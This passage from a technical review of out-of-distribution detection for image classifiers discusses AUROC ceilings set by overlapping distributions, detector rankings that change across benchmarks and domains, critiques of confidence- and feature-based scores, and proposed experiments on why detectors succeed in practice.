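There is some evidence that ID and OOD data really do overlap. Krumpl and colleagues examined the OOD images that PRISM accepted and found that many had overlapping ID and OOD content or belonged to categories that were hard to tell apart. In others, the unfamiliar object was only a small part of a familiar kind of scene. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and co-authors, who found that more than half the images in some older OOD test sets contained objects from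 ID classes. They created NINCO to fix this.

Overlap puts a ceiling on every detector. Let o be the probability that P and Q share, ∫ min(p, q). The ROC curve of any score can then rise at most 1 − o above the diagonal, and the area under it satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1 − o²/2.

In the example with intervals, o is 0.5 and the ceiling is 87.5%, which the best score reaches. With an overlap of o, the best possible AUROC is also at least 1 − o/2, so overlap alone could explain nearest neighbours' 89.9% on CIFAR-100 only if o were at least about 0.2. Photographs of different kinds of object seem unlikely to overlap that much, so most of the error probably has another cause.

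### How rankings change with the out-distribution

If no score is best for every Q, the ranking of detectors should change from one test set to another, and it does. Among the 23 detectors tested with CIFAR-10 as the training data, nearest neighbours ranks first by AUROC on CIFAR-100 and seventh on house numbers, while FeatNorm ranks sixteenth and first, respectively. Both tests use the same training data and network, so only Q differs.

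The differences are larger across fields, where P changes too. These are mean AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | Natural images | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 |
| Energy score | 70.1 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 |
| GRAM | 87.5 | 75.1 | 97.6 |
| MDSEns | 74.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |

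GRAM measures how unusual the correlations between features are at each layer. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and, unlike the others, uses OOD examples to set each layer's weight. It is the best of the 23 detectors on medical images, but its AUROC on ImageNet-1k is 54.4%. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, MDSEns has an AUROC of 66.5% on far-OOD images and a below-chance 46.7% on near-OOD images.

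The weights in MDSEns show why the results transfer badly. Krumpl and colleagues calibrated MDSEns on one OOD dataset at a time. It relied on early layers for some medical images, middle layers for surgical video, and late layers for ImageNet-1k. The weights differed even between SSB-Hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k.

PRISM has the best average rank over 140 test cases, about 3.0 out of 23, so a method can be good in many settings without being best in all of them. However, PRISM's developers ran the comparison, and they added extreme test sets that count for a third of each CIFAR-10 average. PRISM does best on those sets, while nearest neighbours outperforms it on CIFAR-10's two near-OOD sets.

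The training recipe also affects detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate versions, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Some techniques that raise accuracy also compress the features and narrow the range of the logits, which hurts detectors that rely on them.

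### Do these scores measure the right thing?

A classifier's features and confidence may be the wrong basis for a detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a feature-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, while softmax and energy scores measure how sure the classifier is of a label. Neither measures whether the input came from P. The published conference version, the position paper *Position*, claims that no adjustment to these scores will fix the mismatch.

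In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had never required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features almost coincided, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. In another experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues tested how well confidence scores separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside ImageNet-1k, and found an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other confidence scores also averaged above 60%.

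They then asked how much of a detector's error comes from the features and how much from the score. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier with access to both ID and OOD features, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest network they tested, that error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, and a more flexible classifier given OOD examples might do better. For example, if ID features lay on a circle and OOD features at its centre, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

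The experiment on feature selection gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for a given OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The ID data were the same throughout, so a learner couldn't have told from them which directions to keep. This resembles the impossibility proofs, where one P is compatible with several Qs that need different detectors.

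More ID training data doesn't necessarily improve OOD detection. Some detectors score an input by the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the classifier's exact weights, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that this signal weakened as they added ID training data, because the added data reduced uncertainty about the weights. With unlimited data, this uncertainty would vanish for all inputs, including OOD ones.

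One of Li and colleagues' language tests is less convincing. They took a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on a second dataset for the same task, drawn from image captions. At the usual threshold, at least 95% of the new examples were classified as in-distribution. But the labels mean the same thing in both datasets, so a user might well prefer a correct answer to a warning. Li and colleagues say that coping with such changes is often a better goal than detecting them.

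Their general conclusion goes further than their experiments support. A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful in an application where OOD inputs happen to have unusual features. They recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution, but this probability depends on Q, so such a method would need OOD data or an assumption about Q.

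Balachandran responds to this argument and describes his findings as complementary. He had measured an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, for a detector of unfamiliar documents. The test was mistaken because its "unfamiliar" class, office memos, was in the training data, so the detector was right to treat memos as familiar. When he removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

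He then tested 24 standard pairs of datasets for the same mistake. The test flagged one, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, which he attributes to the difficulty of the pair. In 19 settings without the mistake, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector trained without them matched it. In one of these settings, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88% and the detectors reached 51% to 60%. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that the information is often present in the network but hard to use without OOD examples. The paper is a preprint by a single author, so these results need replication.

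### Three explanations of practical success

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties and the samples are "average-case". Pretraining is another explanation, since a network may already have been trained on images like the test outliers.

**Helpful properties of the data.** Fang and colleagues argue that, under their theory, detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. The high scores on handwritten digits fit this. PRISM's average AUROC stays between 93.0% and 93.5% whether it keeps 128 directions or 768, which adds a little evidence that ID features vary in relatively few directions. If they do, the far-OOD bound needs fewer examples. But a high score doesn't establish a gap between the supports, and the scores on industrial images show that unrelated content doesn't guarantee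 one.

A direct test would fix the network and the distance threshold τ before anyone looks at the OOD data. Researchers would then collect many new kinds of image and sort them by the distance from their features to those of the nearest training example. If a gap explains the success, the detector should do well whenever the gap is present, however familiar the content, and should fail on images that are just as unfamiliar but whose features lie close to the training data.

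**Average-case performance.** A benchmark average can hide a complete failure. If a detector has an AUROC of 97% on 49 kinds of texture and 50% on another, its average is still 96%. Something like this happens in the texture dataset that Li and colleagues used, where confidence-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images. The training sample can also be better than the worst case. In the earlier example with a uniform P on the unit square, about 100 examples were enough, while the general bound required 3,700.

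To test this explanation, researchers could compute the AUROC for each of several hundred categories that were not used to design any detector. They would pick the worst categories using half of the images and measure them again on the other half, to rule out low scores caused by random variation in the first half. If some categories stay near chance while the average stays high, the success is average-case. If all the categories shared a property that helps detection, even the worst should do well.

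The best evidence that earlier exposure to the outliers helps detection comes from Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 networks. Some had been trained on the larger ImageNet-21K before their final training on ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set drawn from ImageNet-21K, these networks had a much higher AUROC, although their accuracy on ImageNet-1k was barely different. The CLIP-based detector may benefit in a similar way. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 37.3%, while the lowest among the 23 detectors on ResNet-18 is 50.9%. However, CLIP's larger network and the detector's use of text could also explain the difference.

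Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because FeatNorm reached 98.8% on house numbers in the CIFAR-10 tests, where the ResNet-18 was trained only on CIFAR-10. Exposure may also help only with things similar to the examples shown in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

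The cleanest test of whether exposure during pretraining matters would be to train two networks from scratch on the same large collection, but with a chosen set of categories replaced by the same number of other images for one network. Both networks would then learn the same ID task and be tested on the chosen categories and on control categories that neither had seen. If exposure matters, the network that saw the chosen categories should be better at flagging those and no better on the controls. If the two networks perform equally well on both sets, whatever pretraining contributes comes from the general variety of the data. Removing categories from a collection as large as CLIP's is hard, but photographs of products that first appeared after its data were collected could serve the same purpose.
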